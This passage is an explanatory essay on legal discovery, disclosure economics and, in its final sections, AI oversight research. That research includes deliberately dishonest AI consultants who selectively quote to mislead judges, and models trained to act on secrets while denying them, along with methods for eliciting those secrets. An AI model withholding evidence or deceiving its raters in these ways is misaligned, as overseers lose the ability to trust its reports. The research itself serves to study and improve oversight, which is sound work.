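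That seems hard on the publishers. A question about the origin of each dataset would ordinarily cover where the books came from, and an outsider had no reason to name BitTorrent. Still, a party that knows about a related lawsuit can read its filings and ask follow-up questions. The publishers could have asked how Anthropic obtained each dataset, and because the answer was directly relevant to their copyright claims, they wouldn't have needed to prove that anything was missing. Lee was also deciding only whether they could change their complaint so late. The Washington court in *Fisons* was deciding whether the company's answers were misleading, which didn't depend on how quickly Klicpera had noticed.

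The publishers filed a second suit in January 2026. It covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). In November a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but allowed the publishers to amend them, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports. Anthropic had not asked the judge to dismiss the claim that the company itself infringed by torrenting. The first suit continues without the BitTorrent claims.

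### Testing the discarded documents

A party without copies or a helpful second lawsuit can ask the other side to test its own production. The responding party takes a random sample of the documents that it collected but didn't produce, either because they matched no search term or because reviewers judged them irrelevant. A reviewer then checks whether any of the sampled documents should have gone to the requesting party. Lawyers call this an elusion test.

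Suppose the drug company discarded a million documents and found nothing relevant in a random sample of 3,000 of them. If a fraction *p* of the discarded documents were relevant, the chance of drawing 3,000 without finding a relevant one would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001, or 0.1 percent, which is the 95 percent upper bound. When a sample contains no relevant documents, dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this bound. Even at 0.1 percent, the million discarded documents would include 1,000 relevant ones.

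The test is even less informative about a single decisive document. If there is one such memo among the million, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3 percent chance of including it. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, the company would have to review 950,000 documents. A clean sample is still good evidence that the search didn't miss a large class of documents. If staff had written "TPH" for theophylline in 10,000 relevant messages that the search terms overlooked, the sample would contain about 30 of them.

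A sample also cannot correct for a bad collection or a biased reviewer. Sampling Duke's four hard drives would not have turned up chats that existed only on Yahoo's servers. If Fisons had reviewed a sample that included the 1981 letter, its lawyers would presumably have called the letter irrelevant, as they did in the lawsuit.

*Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023) was a patent case about fans worn around the neck. According to the law firm Sidley, the court-appointed special master, Philip Favro, had Deal Genius sample the emails it had not produced. The sample of 2,397 contained two relevant documents. At that rate, the full unproduced set of about 660,000 would contain about 530 more. O2COOL then asked for a further search of that set, which found 28 documents, all relevant. Another search found 18, and Favro ordered Deal Genius to produce them.

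Favro doubted the sample partly because it contained none of the 28 documents. That is weak evidence against it, since a sample of 2,397 from 660,000 would miss all 28 about nine times in ten even if Deal Genius drew it perfectly. The better reason to search further was that two relevant documents in the sample are consistent with as many as 1,700 in the whole set, at the same 95 percent level. O2COOL was also right to follow the random sample with targeted searches, because a search based on names and terms is far more likely to find a particular document than random sampling, which estimates how much a party missed.

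### What judges want to see first

If the drug company won't explain the gaps or test its production, the physician may want to ask who chose the mailboxes, which search terms the company used, and whether anyone turned off automatic deletion. Questions about how the responding party preserved, searched for and selected its documents are called discovery on discovery.

Until 2015, Rule 26 expressly allowed a party to ask about the "existence, description, nature, custody, condition, and location" of documents. The advisory committee removed those words only to shorten the rule. It wrote in its note that such discovery was "so deeply entrenched in practice" that the rule no longer had to mention it, and that courts should still permit it when relevant and proportional. It added that a party may need detailed information about the other side's computer systems to write intelligent requests.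 On a natural reading, the physician can therefore ask which databases hold reports of side effects without first proving that the company did anything wrong.

Many judges nonetheless demand proof of a failure before they allow questions about the search. In *LKQ v. Kia* (2023), LKQ, a maker of replacement car parts, wanted a ruling that it had not infringed Kia's design patents. Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani had ordered both sides to describe their searches for electronic records. After reading Kia's description, LKQ served a deposition notice with 13 topics, 11 of them about how Kia had collected its documents.

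As Sidley explains, Harjani reasoned that Rule 26 allows discovery about claims and defenses, and a party's search for documents is neither. No other rule directly authorizes questions about the search. He found the authority only in Rule 26(g), because a court can order more discovery as a sanction when a party fails to make a reasonable inquiry. The requesting party must therefore file a motion with concrete evidence of a specific and material failure. He wrote that such discovery should be "the exception, not the norm".

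LKQ pointed out that several of the designers who had invented the patented parts had no documents. This is the same kind of gap as the marketing manager's missing emails, but Harjani didn't think it was enough. The designers' documents would have dated from long before the lawsuit, when nobody had a duty to keep them, and other Kia employees had produced the documents that LKQ wanted. He also relied on Kia's lawyers' certification that they had made a reasonable inquiry, noting that Kia knew what sanctions it would face if evidence later showed it had misled the court.

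Other judges have applied a similar test even when the responding party admitted losing records. In *Greer v. Moon* (2025), a copyright case in Utah, Russell Greer represented himself against Joshua Moon, who publishes the website Kiwi Farms. Moon asked for documents from Greer's earlier lawsuits. Greer sent what he could recover and explained that he had lost both his laptops. Moon then demanded every document about the loss or deletion of any record relevant to the case since July 2020, and about Greer's efforts to preserve or recover such records.

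Magistrate Judge Jared Bennett refused Moon's demand. In the *Memorandum Decision and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, he called Moon's claim that Greer had lost or destroyed numerous records "pure speculation". That description is odd, because Greer had partly admitted the claim. But Moon could get the earlier court filings from public dockets, and his demand covered any record that might bear on the case. A narrower question, such as when Greer lost the laptops and whether he had backed them up, would have been much harder to refuse.

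*Doe v. Wesleyan University* (2021) is more favorable to the requesting party. Wesleyan had expelled a student for cheating on exams she took on Moodle, its online learning system, and she sued. She asked the university to list all the devices its staff had used for messages about her allegations, and all those used to run Moodle in the summer of 2017. Sidley reports that Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish quoted the words preserved in the 2015 committee note and accepted that parties may seek discovery about whether documents exist and where they are. He also said that courts may order discovery to test whether a production is complete.

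But Farrish still refused to order the lists of devices. The student already had nearly 3,000 pages of communications, and when Farrish asked her lawyer whether they had expected any documents they hadn't received, the lawyer couldn't say for certain. Farrish did order Wesleyan to produce documents about how Moodle recorded time. Wesleyan had compared the student's phone search history with the times in Moodle's logs, and she argued that her phone might have used a different time zone. That argument gave him a specific reason to doubt one piece of evidence, which the request for the lists had not.

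Zubulake would probably have passed even Harjani's test, because she could show the court emails that UBS had not produced. LKQ could point only to an absence of documents, which had a plausible explanation. A party that didn't happen to keep copies will therefore find it much harder to get beyond suspicion.

### Does the rule require evidence that only discovery can supply?

Cen and colleagues call this problem a "Catch-22". They call its result the "privatization of proof", in which a private company can demand a justification for access while withholding the evidence needed to give one.

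Cen and colleagues' best evidence comes from disputes over TrueAllele, a computer program that analyzes DNA evidence. Defendants wanted its source code so their experts could look for errors. The researchers found 24 proceedings in which a party had sought the code, and in 21 of them the court did not compel disclosure. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court refused partly because the defense expert already understood the program's general method from published articles and patents. An expert who has studied the program may therefore seem not to need the code, while one who knows little about it can only speculate.

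A New Jersey court took the opposite view in *Pickett* (2021). It noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered as proof that the program worked. The defense also had evidence from a similar program called FST. Experts who examined FST's code had found that it left out some of the DNA data, and later work showed that this could exaggerate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have learned of the omission from FST's documentation. The experts saw the code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release, so the *Pickett* defendant's argument for access to TrueAllele's code depended partly on that order.

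The survey doesn't measure how often courts refuse discovery on discovery. It also differs from the physician's case, because source code is a trade secret that everyone knows exists, while nobody outside the physician's opponent, the company, knows what documents it has. The 24 proceedings exclude cases in which the parties agreed on access without a dispute. A refusal also isn't necessarily wrong, since the code may have contained no error that mattered. But the survey does show that courts have accepted the circular argument, and *Pickett* shows how much a party can depend on evidence from elsewhere.

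Klicpera, Zubulake, the Benavides family and the music publishers also got their proof from outside their opponents' productions. But these are only the cases that came to light, and such cases would probably involve outside proof under almost any rule.

### The argument for requiring proof

The judges who demand concrete evidence have several good reasons. The first is that no production can prove that nothing is missing, so a losing party can always imagine a memo that would have helped it. If the drug company explains how it chose its search terms, the physician can ask why it rejected others, and then how it decided which mailboxes to search. In *Doe*, Farrish quoted a warning from an earlier ruling that discovery could continue "ad infinitum".

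Questioning a party about its search also costs money. LKQ's 11 topics would have required Kia to prepare one or more witnesses on the history of its own search, and their testimony would not have helped decide whether LKQ had copied a car part. A rich party could use the same tactic to exhaust a poor one, and Greer had no lawyer to answer such demands for him. Bennett wrote that a party must make a reasonable search but need not guarantee a perfect one. A reasonable search would no longer be enough if every missed email justified a second round of questions.

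The Supreme Court's *Hickman* decision allowed parties to inquire into each other's facts, but it also protected the notes and strategies that a lawyer prepares for a case. A list of the search terms that a company's lawyers considered and rejected, or their notes from custodian interviews, may reveal which documents worry them. The physician can ask where the company keeps call notes without learning any of this, but asking why the lawyers skipped a particular mailbox is much closer to asking what they think of the case.

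Finally, courts often assume that the responding party knows best how to search its own systems. Bennett relied on this in *Greer*, and it's usually true. But it is a better reason to let the company design the search than to keep the design secret. Duke knew his accounts better than anyone and still failed to search them. Similar reasoning led Delaware to have each side propose its own custodians, but there the other side gets to see the list.

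These reasons mostly concern questions about how lawyers searched, and apply less to questions about what records exist. An early interrogatory about databases costs little, reveals no strategy and is fully answered once the company lists them. The 2015 note expressly allows for it. A judge who treats that question as discovery on discovery creates the Catch-22 unnecessarily, because the physician needs the answer to show that the company skipped something. The physician should therefore ask before the production, when the purpose is clearly to write better requests. The student in *Doe* gave that reason for wanting the lists, but discovery had by then been under way for nearly two years, and Farrish didn't accept it.

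The amount of proof needed for questions about the search itself could depend on the size of the request. Cen and colleagues suggest that judges look for substitutes, since a less sensitive or expensive kind of access can often provide the same information. A missing attachment might justify an order to find one email, and an unexplained gap in the weekly reports might justify a search of one mailbox for those seven weeks. In *Zubulake*, Scheindlin similarly had UBS restore five of the 94 tapes before she decided about the rest. She learned more from the 600 emails about what the other tapes might contain than she could have from either side's predictions.

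## Why does knowing that evidence exists make it harder to withhold?

Even if a judge refuses to act on the physician's suspicions, the physician can act on them in settlement talks. If the drug company is silent about whether it ever studied theophylline in children, the physician can consider that silence when deciding how much to accept. Economists have worked out what someone in this position should conclude. They call the side that may hold evidence the sender and the side that must interpret its disclosures or silence the receiver.

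### Apples in a box

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can say nothing, or something vague like "at least three", but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterward. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

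The argument also works in steps. Suppose the physician knows that the company has a study showing how strong its case is, on a scale from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (unbeatable). Before reading it, the physician thinks every value equally likely. If the physician took silence to mean an average study, worth 0.5, the company would disclose any study better than that. Silence would then mean a study below 0.5, worth 0.25 on average, so the company would disclose anything above 0.25. Each step of this process, which economists call unraveling, halves the value the physician infers from silence, until only a company with the worst possible study has no reason to disclose it.

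Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. Milgrom called this a persuasion game and suggested that such games could model courtroom battles. The salesman can always report everything, so what he reports must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as the full truth would. But a buyer who reasons correctly isn't too optimistic on average. Both can be true only if the buyer is never too optimistic, so the salesman has concealed nothing that matters. The buyer's attitude is "extreme skepticism".

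The buyer doesn't need any experience with this particular seller, as Grossman emphasized, because the conclusion follows from the seller's motives. That suits a lawsuit between strangers. But the argument depends on several assumptions:

- The receiver knows that the sender has the evidence.
- The sender can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it, and the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses.
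- Disclosure costs the sender nothing.
- The receiver knows which findings the sender would want to hide.
- The receiver knows what the sender could have disclosed, and can therefore work out the worst that silence could mean.

Milgrom admitted that the first of these is extreme. In effect, the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no requesting party can do.

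*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) shows how the fourth can go wrong. In its example, a centrist politician knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for a voter. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the worse one and 0.9 from re-electing the centrist, so the centrist loses if the voter learns which challenger is better. Full disclosure is still possible in theory, but only if silence makes the voter at least 90 percent sure that one particular challenger is better, even though the centrist has the same reason to keep quiet in both cases. Similarly, if a report must blame either a company's designers or its factory, and the company would lose either way, the other side can't tell from the company's silence which was at fault.

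### When the company may have nothing

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding information or doesn't have it. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) developed Dye's model further and found that this uncertainty leads managers to disclose only part of what they know.

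Let *p* be the probability that the drug company has a study, and suppose that it withholds any study worth less than some cutoff *x*. Its silence can then have two causes. With probability 1 − *p*, it has no study, and the physician's estimate of its case should stay at 0.5. With probability *p*·*x*, it has a study worth less than *x*, or *x*/2 on average. The physician can't tell which, so the estimate after silence is the weighted average of the two:

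[(1 − *p*)/2 + *p*·*x*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p*·*x*]

A company whose study is worth exactly *x* must do equally well by disclosing it or keeping quiet, so this average must equal *x*. Multiplying out gives

(1 − *p*)(½ − *x*) = *p*·*x*²/2

This is the uniform case of an equation from Jung and Kwon that Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, reproduce for any distribution of values. Its positive solution is

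*x* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

The same algebra gives the chance that a silent company is hiding a study, which is simply 1 − √(1 − *p*).

| Probability that the company has a study | It withholds any study worth less than | Chance that it has a study and withholds it | Chance that a silent company is hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
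| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

Suppose the physician initially puts the probability that the company has evidence at 0.5, and a witness then testifies at a deposition that the safety committee commissioned a study of children. If the testimony raises that probability to 0.9, silence would leave the physician's estimate at 0.24, not at 0.41 as it would have before, so the company would do better to produce a study worth 0.3. This is true even though nobody outside the company has read the study. The company's lawyers only have to know that the physician has heard the testimony, and they know this because they attended the deposition.

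*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) explains why *p* has such a clear effect. If *p* rises and the cutoff stays the same, the physician's estimate after silence can only fall. If the company instead starts to withhold more, silence is more often a sign of concealment, but the studies it conceals are also better on average, so the estimate could move either way.

However, the worst evidence comes out last. A company with a study worth 0.05 keeps it hidden until the physician is more than 99.7 percent sure that it exists. The letter in the Intal files was presumably that kind of document. So testimony that a document exists will bring out a mediocre one, but the physician still needs a court order to get a disastrous one. The testimony helps there too, because it lets the physician name the document in a request. A little more suspicion doesn't necessarily reduce hiding. As *p* rises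 from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance that the company is withholding a study rises from 21 to 25 percent, because the company is more likely to have one.

An honest company is also hurt if it never did a study but the physician is 90 percent sure that it did. The physician then rates its case at 0.24 instead of 0.5, and in Dye's model the company has no way to prove that there was no study. In a lawsuit, it can at least explain how it keeps records and where it searched. An honest company therefore has a reason to answer questions about its search, even ones it could probably persuade a judge to disallow.

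Gietzmann and Ostaszewski point out that Dye assumed investors knew *p* without explaining how they had learned it. Much of a litigant's work is learning it. Interrogatories, depositions and stray references in other documents change the litigant's estimate of the probability that a particular record exists.

A company may also release a document it has been withholding after bad news emerges from another source. Jung and Kwon describe managers who release information only after investors have learned something worse on their own. If the physician found hospital records that lowered the estimate to 0.2, the company might then produce its study worth 0.3. When a helpful document appears right after a damaging one, there is reason to ask how long the company has had it.

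### Choosing which fact to check

Often the physician can check some of the company's claims but not all of them, because each check costs money or uses up a deposition. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener who must accept or reject a speaker's request and can verify only one of two facts. The speaker knows both facts and wants the listener to accept regardless of what they are.

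In one of their examples, a job applicant has held two similar jobs, and the employer has time to call only one of the previous bosses. Suppose the applicant's score in each job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the employer wants to hire only applicants whose two scores add up to at least 1. An employer who always calls the first boss and hires anyone who scored at least 0.5 will be wrong a quarter of the time. If the employer instead lets the applicant choose which boss to call and requires a score of at least two-thirds, the employer will be wrong only a sixth of the time, and no other rule does better. The choice helps because an applicant who did badly in the first job but very well in the second will send the employer to the second boss.

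Sometimes it's better to choose at random which evidence to check than to let the speaker choose. In another example, a suspect's lawyer claims that two witnesses have contradicted each other, and the judge wants to release the suspect only if they have. The judge can investigate only one witness, and one statement can't show whether the two agree. So the judge makes the lawyer report both statements, then tosses a coin to decide which witness to check. If the statements differ, the lawyer can tell the truth and pass the check. If they are the same, the lawyer has to lie about one of them, and the judge catches the lie half the time. With three equally likely versions of each statement, the judge makes a mistake one time in six. Without the coin, the best rule fails two times in nine, because a lawyer who can predict which witness the judge will check will lie about the other.

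Glazer and Rubinstein prove that with two facts the listener never needs randomization more complicated than a fair coin flip, and never has to be wrong more than a third of the time. The one-third limit holds because the listener can choose the better of two simple rules. If a fraction *d* of requests deserve acceptance, rejecting them all is wrong with probability *d*, and checking one fact at random is wrong with probability at most (1 − *d*)/2. The smaller of these can't exceed one-third. The listener also doesn't have to be bound by the rule, because when the speaker responds to it optimally, the listener has no reason to depart from it.

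The physician should therefore get the company to commit to a full account before revealing which part the physician will check. For example, the company could first describe what is in each of its ten databases, and the physician could then ask for a sample from one. Zubulake had a similar advantage when she, not UBS, picked the five backup tapes to restore. Random checks should work even better in court than in the model, where a speaker caught lying loses only the request. An AI rater that can open only one of an assistant's sources could likewise get a full account of them before revealing which one it will open. But the listener in these examples always knows what the two facts are, and a requesting party often doesn't.

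### Costs and dates

A company may keep a study secret even when everyone knows it has one, if disclosure would do it enough harm. Suppose that disclosing the study would do 0.1 of harm on the same scale, perhaps because competitors would read it. If the company withholds everything below a cutoff *x*, silence is worth *x*/2, and disclosing a study at the cutoff is worth *x* − 0.1. These are equal when *x* is 0.2. A harm of 0.1 therefore lets the company withhold about as much bad evidence as a 6 percent chance that it has no study.

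*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two explanations by assuming that the cost of disclosure varies and only the sender knows it. If the cost is always the same, the result is the calculation above. If it is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye's model, because a company with no study stays silent just as one with an infinite cost would. The cost can include the risk of lawsuits or the reactions of regulators and customers, and it is negative if the sender faces a penalty for silence. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts, which contained a good deal of bad news. A single fixed cost can't explain that, because only managers with good enough news would disclose.

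Costs don't always prevent full disclosure either. When disastrous results are common enough, silence looks so bad that even a company with poor results will pay to show they aren't worse.

A sender may also choose when to disclose. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) studies a situation that can change between good and bad, and a sender who obtains one piece of evidence about it at a random moment. If the evidence carries a verifiable date, the sender discloses good evidence immediately, because waiting can't make it look fresh. The sender holds bad evidence until it is old enough that the situation may well have improved, and disclosing it no longer lowers the receiver's opinion. Without dates, a patient sender whom the receiver already regards favorably may save good evidence and present it later as new. Bad evidence may come out only after long delays, or never.

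This applies best to facts that can change, such as whether a factory is still contaminated. What Fisons knew in 1985 doesn't change, so an old memo about it is not out of date. But a company can present a five-year-old safety test as if it described the current product, and requesting the date of each test prevents this.

### How a lawsuit differs

In all these disclosure models except Glazer and Rubinstein's, the sender can keep quiet but can't lie. But Duke and Qualcomm's lawyers lied or made false statements, and a company that receives an interrogatory usually has to say something. A bare denial should not change the physician's estimate, because a company with a bad study would deny having it too. A denial under oath is stronger evidence if the company fears punishment for perjury, but only if someone has looked for the study first. Qualcomm failed to search for the relevant documents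 before its first corporate witness testified.

In Dye's model with *p* = 0.5, adding a penalty for withholding worth 0.1 on the physician's scale would lower the cutoff from 0.41 to 0.32, and a penalty of 0.5 would end withholding entirely. The effect depends on the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. In the Fisons case, the sanction was only about 5 percent of what the company paid the family, and the company would probably have faced none without the anonymous sender.

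The models mostly assume a single piece of evidence, but a company may have millions of documents. Milgrom did consider a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This works because the buyer knows how many facts there are. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) studies people who pass on a growing and unknown number of signals to their successors, such as parents who tell their children stories about whether hard work pays. As messages get through more reliably, people pass on only the most favorable signals, which is the opposite of Dye's result. A manager who discloses in Dye's model has nothing left to hide, whereas each good story a parent tells suggests that the parent has also heard some bad ones and left them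 out.

A lawsuit isn't a chain of generations, and Antić and Pei say a one-time disclosure game can turn out differently. Their result is still a reason not to treat a large document production, like Qualcomm's, as a sign of openness.

A document can also help a company with one audience and hurt it with another. The warnings about theophylline that helped Fisons sell Intal were damaging in court. A receiver judging whether such a document exists would do better to ask who else the company was trying to persuade. A receiver who thinks only about the lawsuit might assume that no company would write such warnings, and so underestimate the probability that they exist.

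The hardest assumption to meet is that the receiver knows what evidence could exist. Grossman wrote in a footnote that if only a few specific facts matter, "a buyer would simply ask the seller" about them. A law that requires disclosure may help when the buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", as with the many possible defects in a house. He still distrusted such laws, because disappointed buyers could sue and search the seller's records, and sellers would protect themselves by disclosing so much that nobody could find the important parts.

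A party can only be suspicious of silence about a subject it has thought of. The physician can estimate the probability that a study of children exists, because drug companies do such studies, but Klicpera had no similar reason to wonder about the Intal files.

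## How well do AI raters judge when only the assistant has seen the evidence?

Klicpera had to judge Fisons's answers from whatever the company chose to show him. AI researchers have created a small-scale version of this situation, in which a judge answers a question about a story without reading it and has to rely on someone who has. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can count how often the judge gets it wrong, which nobody can do for lawsuits.

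### A story that the judge can't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) took its questions from a hard reading test on science-fiction stories. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, and each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The judges were people who saw only the question and the two answers.

In one version, called consultancy, a single expert who had read the story argued for one of the answers, chosen at random, so about half the consultants defended a wrong answer. In the other version, called debate, two experts argued for opposite answers. Experts could quote short passages, and the software marked genuine quotations so that nobody could pass off an invented one. After each round the judge could comment and ask questions, then either continue, for a small points penalty, or stop and decide.

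Making half the consultants lie is meant as a worst case. Developers train many AI models on ratings of their answers, and a rater who can't tell true answers from false ones will reward whatever sounds true.

Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies when the experts were human, most of them from New York University's debate team. When the expert was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the figures were 78 and 80 percent, too close to tell apart. GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. In its consultancies, judges were right 87 percent of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74 percent when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40 percent of the time.

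In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, make all the arguments. It wrote 16 drafts of each and submitted the one that a model rated most persuasive. The researchers also tested AI judges.

| Who judged whom | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
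| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 50% (chance) | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
| AI judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

An AI rater with one assistant to question is in the same position as the AI judge in a consultancy. That judge was right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while human judges did far better with the same kind of consultant. The AI judges had weaknesses a consultant could exploit, such as preferring longer arguments. They also sometimes believed quotations that the software had not verified, despite instructions to ignore them. When Khan and colleagues made the consultants more persuasive, the judge's accuracy fell, whereas making debaters more persuasive raised it.

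### The passage that never came up

Both teams read the sessions in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues had about 25 such consultancies with human experts, and in 52 percent of them the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same failure in 74 percent of a larger set of such consultancies, and attributed only 14 percent of the wrong verdicts to the judge being too trusting.

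The dishonest consultants quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that would have shown it was wrong. In the experiment with human experts, consultants revealed 5.8 percent of the story on average, and debaters revealed 3.5 percent. The judges in consultancies made more mistakes even though they saw more of the text. Broadcom was in a similar position when it received 1.2 million pages from Qualcomm without the emails that mattered.

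Judges often suspected that something was missing and asked for it. When nothing came back, they could not tell whether the consultant had nothing to show or was hiding a passage. The physician in the previous section has the same problem with a silent drug company.

A debate can get around this because the opponent has also read the story and can quote the missing passage. But in 67 percent of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the debater defending the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often overlooking one that would have settled the question.

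Michael and colleagues compare debate to adversarial litigation, but the two differ greatly because both debaters start with the whole story. In the Fisons case, this would have meant letting Klicpera's lawyers read the Intal files before the lawsuit began. Debate avoids the knowledge problem by giving the evidence to an opponent. That can help an AI rater only if a second model can see everything the assistant saw, including the search results the assistant didn't mention.

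### Did asking questions help?

Researchers mostly could not detect that asking questions made judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues ran some debates in which human judges could ask questions and others in which they couldn't, and were surprised to find identical accuracy. When an AI judge asked the questions, accuracy went down.

Asking questions should matter more in a consultancy than in a debate, where the opponent already raises the awkward ones. But every consultancy that Khan and colleagues ran included questions. Either the human judge asked them, or GPT-4-Turbo did and the human read the transcript. The two versions gave similar results, which shows that it made little difference who asked, but not whether asking helped.

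The evidence is mixed on whether longer questioning helps AI judges. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as a consultancy went on, because dishonest consultants grew less convincing. They suspected that continued questioning made the judge less deferential. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), and three of the tasks had an article hidden from the judge. Their judges could ask questions only in consultancies, and cutting the sessions from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

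Michael and colleagues measured how much the judges learned in bits, where one bit would settle a question that starts at even odds. A round of debate between people gave judges 0.09 bits on average, and a round of consultancy gave them 0.01. The consultancy figure averages honest consultants, who moved judges toward the truth, with dishonest ones, who often moved them away from it.

Questioning may still be useful despite these results. The AI judges were told to ask probing questions but weren't trained to choose them, and Michael and colleagues describe some careful interrogations that brought out the right passage. The consultants were also assigned to win and risked only the judge's suspicion if they dodged a question, whereas a company that evades an interrogatory risks a motion to compel and a penalty.

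Two other findings suggest that a rater that can get either the source or an explanation of it should take the source. Kenton and colleagues found that every judge, even the weakest, did best when it read the article itself. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did much better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone.

### A consultant who means what it says

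Most assistants choose their answers rather than drawing them at random, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at sessions in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right 88 percent of the time on the tasks with a hidden article.

The judges were about equally convinced by the consultant whether it was right or wrong. A judge who accepts everything this consultant says will be right 88 percent of the time, as often as the consultant is, without catching a single error. A rater's overall accuracy can therefore be high even when the rater contributes nothing, so the measure that matters is how often it rejects wrong answers. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at rejecting wrong answers, though they also rejected more right ones.

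A lone consultant can also make a mistaken judge more certain. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or a session with a single consultant. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both times, confidence rose by 20.0 percent with the consultant and by 9.9 percent with the debate.

### Finding evidence and checking it

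Debate could help a judge by revealing a passage the judge hasn't seen, or by pointing out a flaw in something the judge can already see. In the remaining six tasks that Kenton and colleagues used, which included mathematics, coding and logic, nothing was hidden from the judge, and debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone. Much of the gain in the hidden-story experiments therefore probably came from showing the judge the right passages.

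*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes the same argument and tests checking by itself. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model, which could see both the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was right. In the debates, a critic also examined the solution and was free to agree with it, so no debater had to defend an answer it considered wrong.

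The judges' score gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. For example, a critic might supply an input that made a program fail, which the judge could then work through. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. Those critics were no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judges largely stopped checking for themselves once a critic had spoken. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, summarizing what the critic said instead.

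Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs. They also found that later rebuttals added no benefit beyond the critic's opening statement. In preliminary tests, letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect either.

People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy in another group changed little with consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group had more room to improve because it began below chance, and its final accuracy was still not much better than guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed.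 In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, although that drop could be due to chance.

If the critic hasn't seen the evidence either, it can help an AI rater only by checking what they can both see. A good critic can find a bug in code they can both read, but it can't tell the rater what was in a search result that neither of them has.

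### Getting a secret out of a model

In other experiments, the hidden information is inside the model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to act on a fact while denying that they knew it. One family hinted at a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another obeyed an instruction hidden in encoded text. The third tailored its advice to the user's gender but claimed not to know it. A smaller model, the auditor, knew what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret itself.

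The model often refused to answer direct questions, and the auditor learned nothing from those refusals. In the best methods, the researchers either wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence, or had it write the user's next message. A lawyer can't make a witness finish a sentence the lawyer started, but anyone who controls how a model generates text can make the model do so.

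These methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender, but a blind guess at gender is right half the time, and the auditor had five guesses at the instructions. They mostly failed on the secret word, though they did better when the researchers also asked for it in another language. Methods that read the model's internal activity generally helped less, partly because a model can refuse a question without the secret appearing in that activity.

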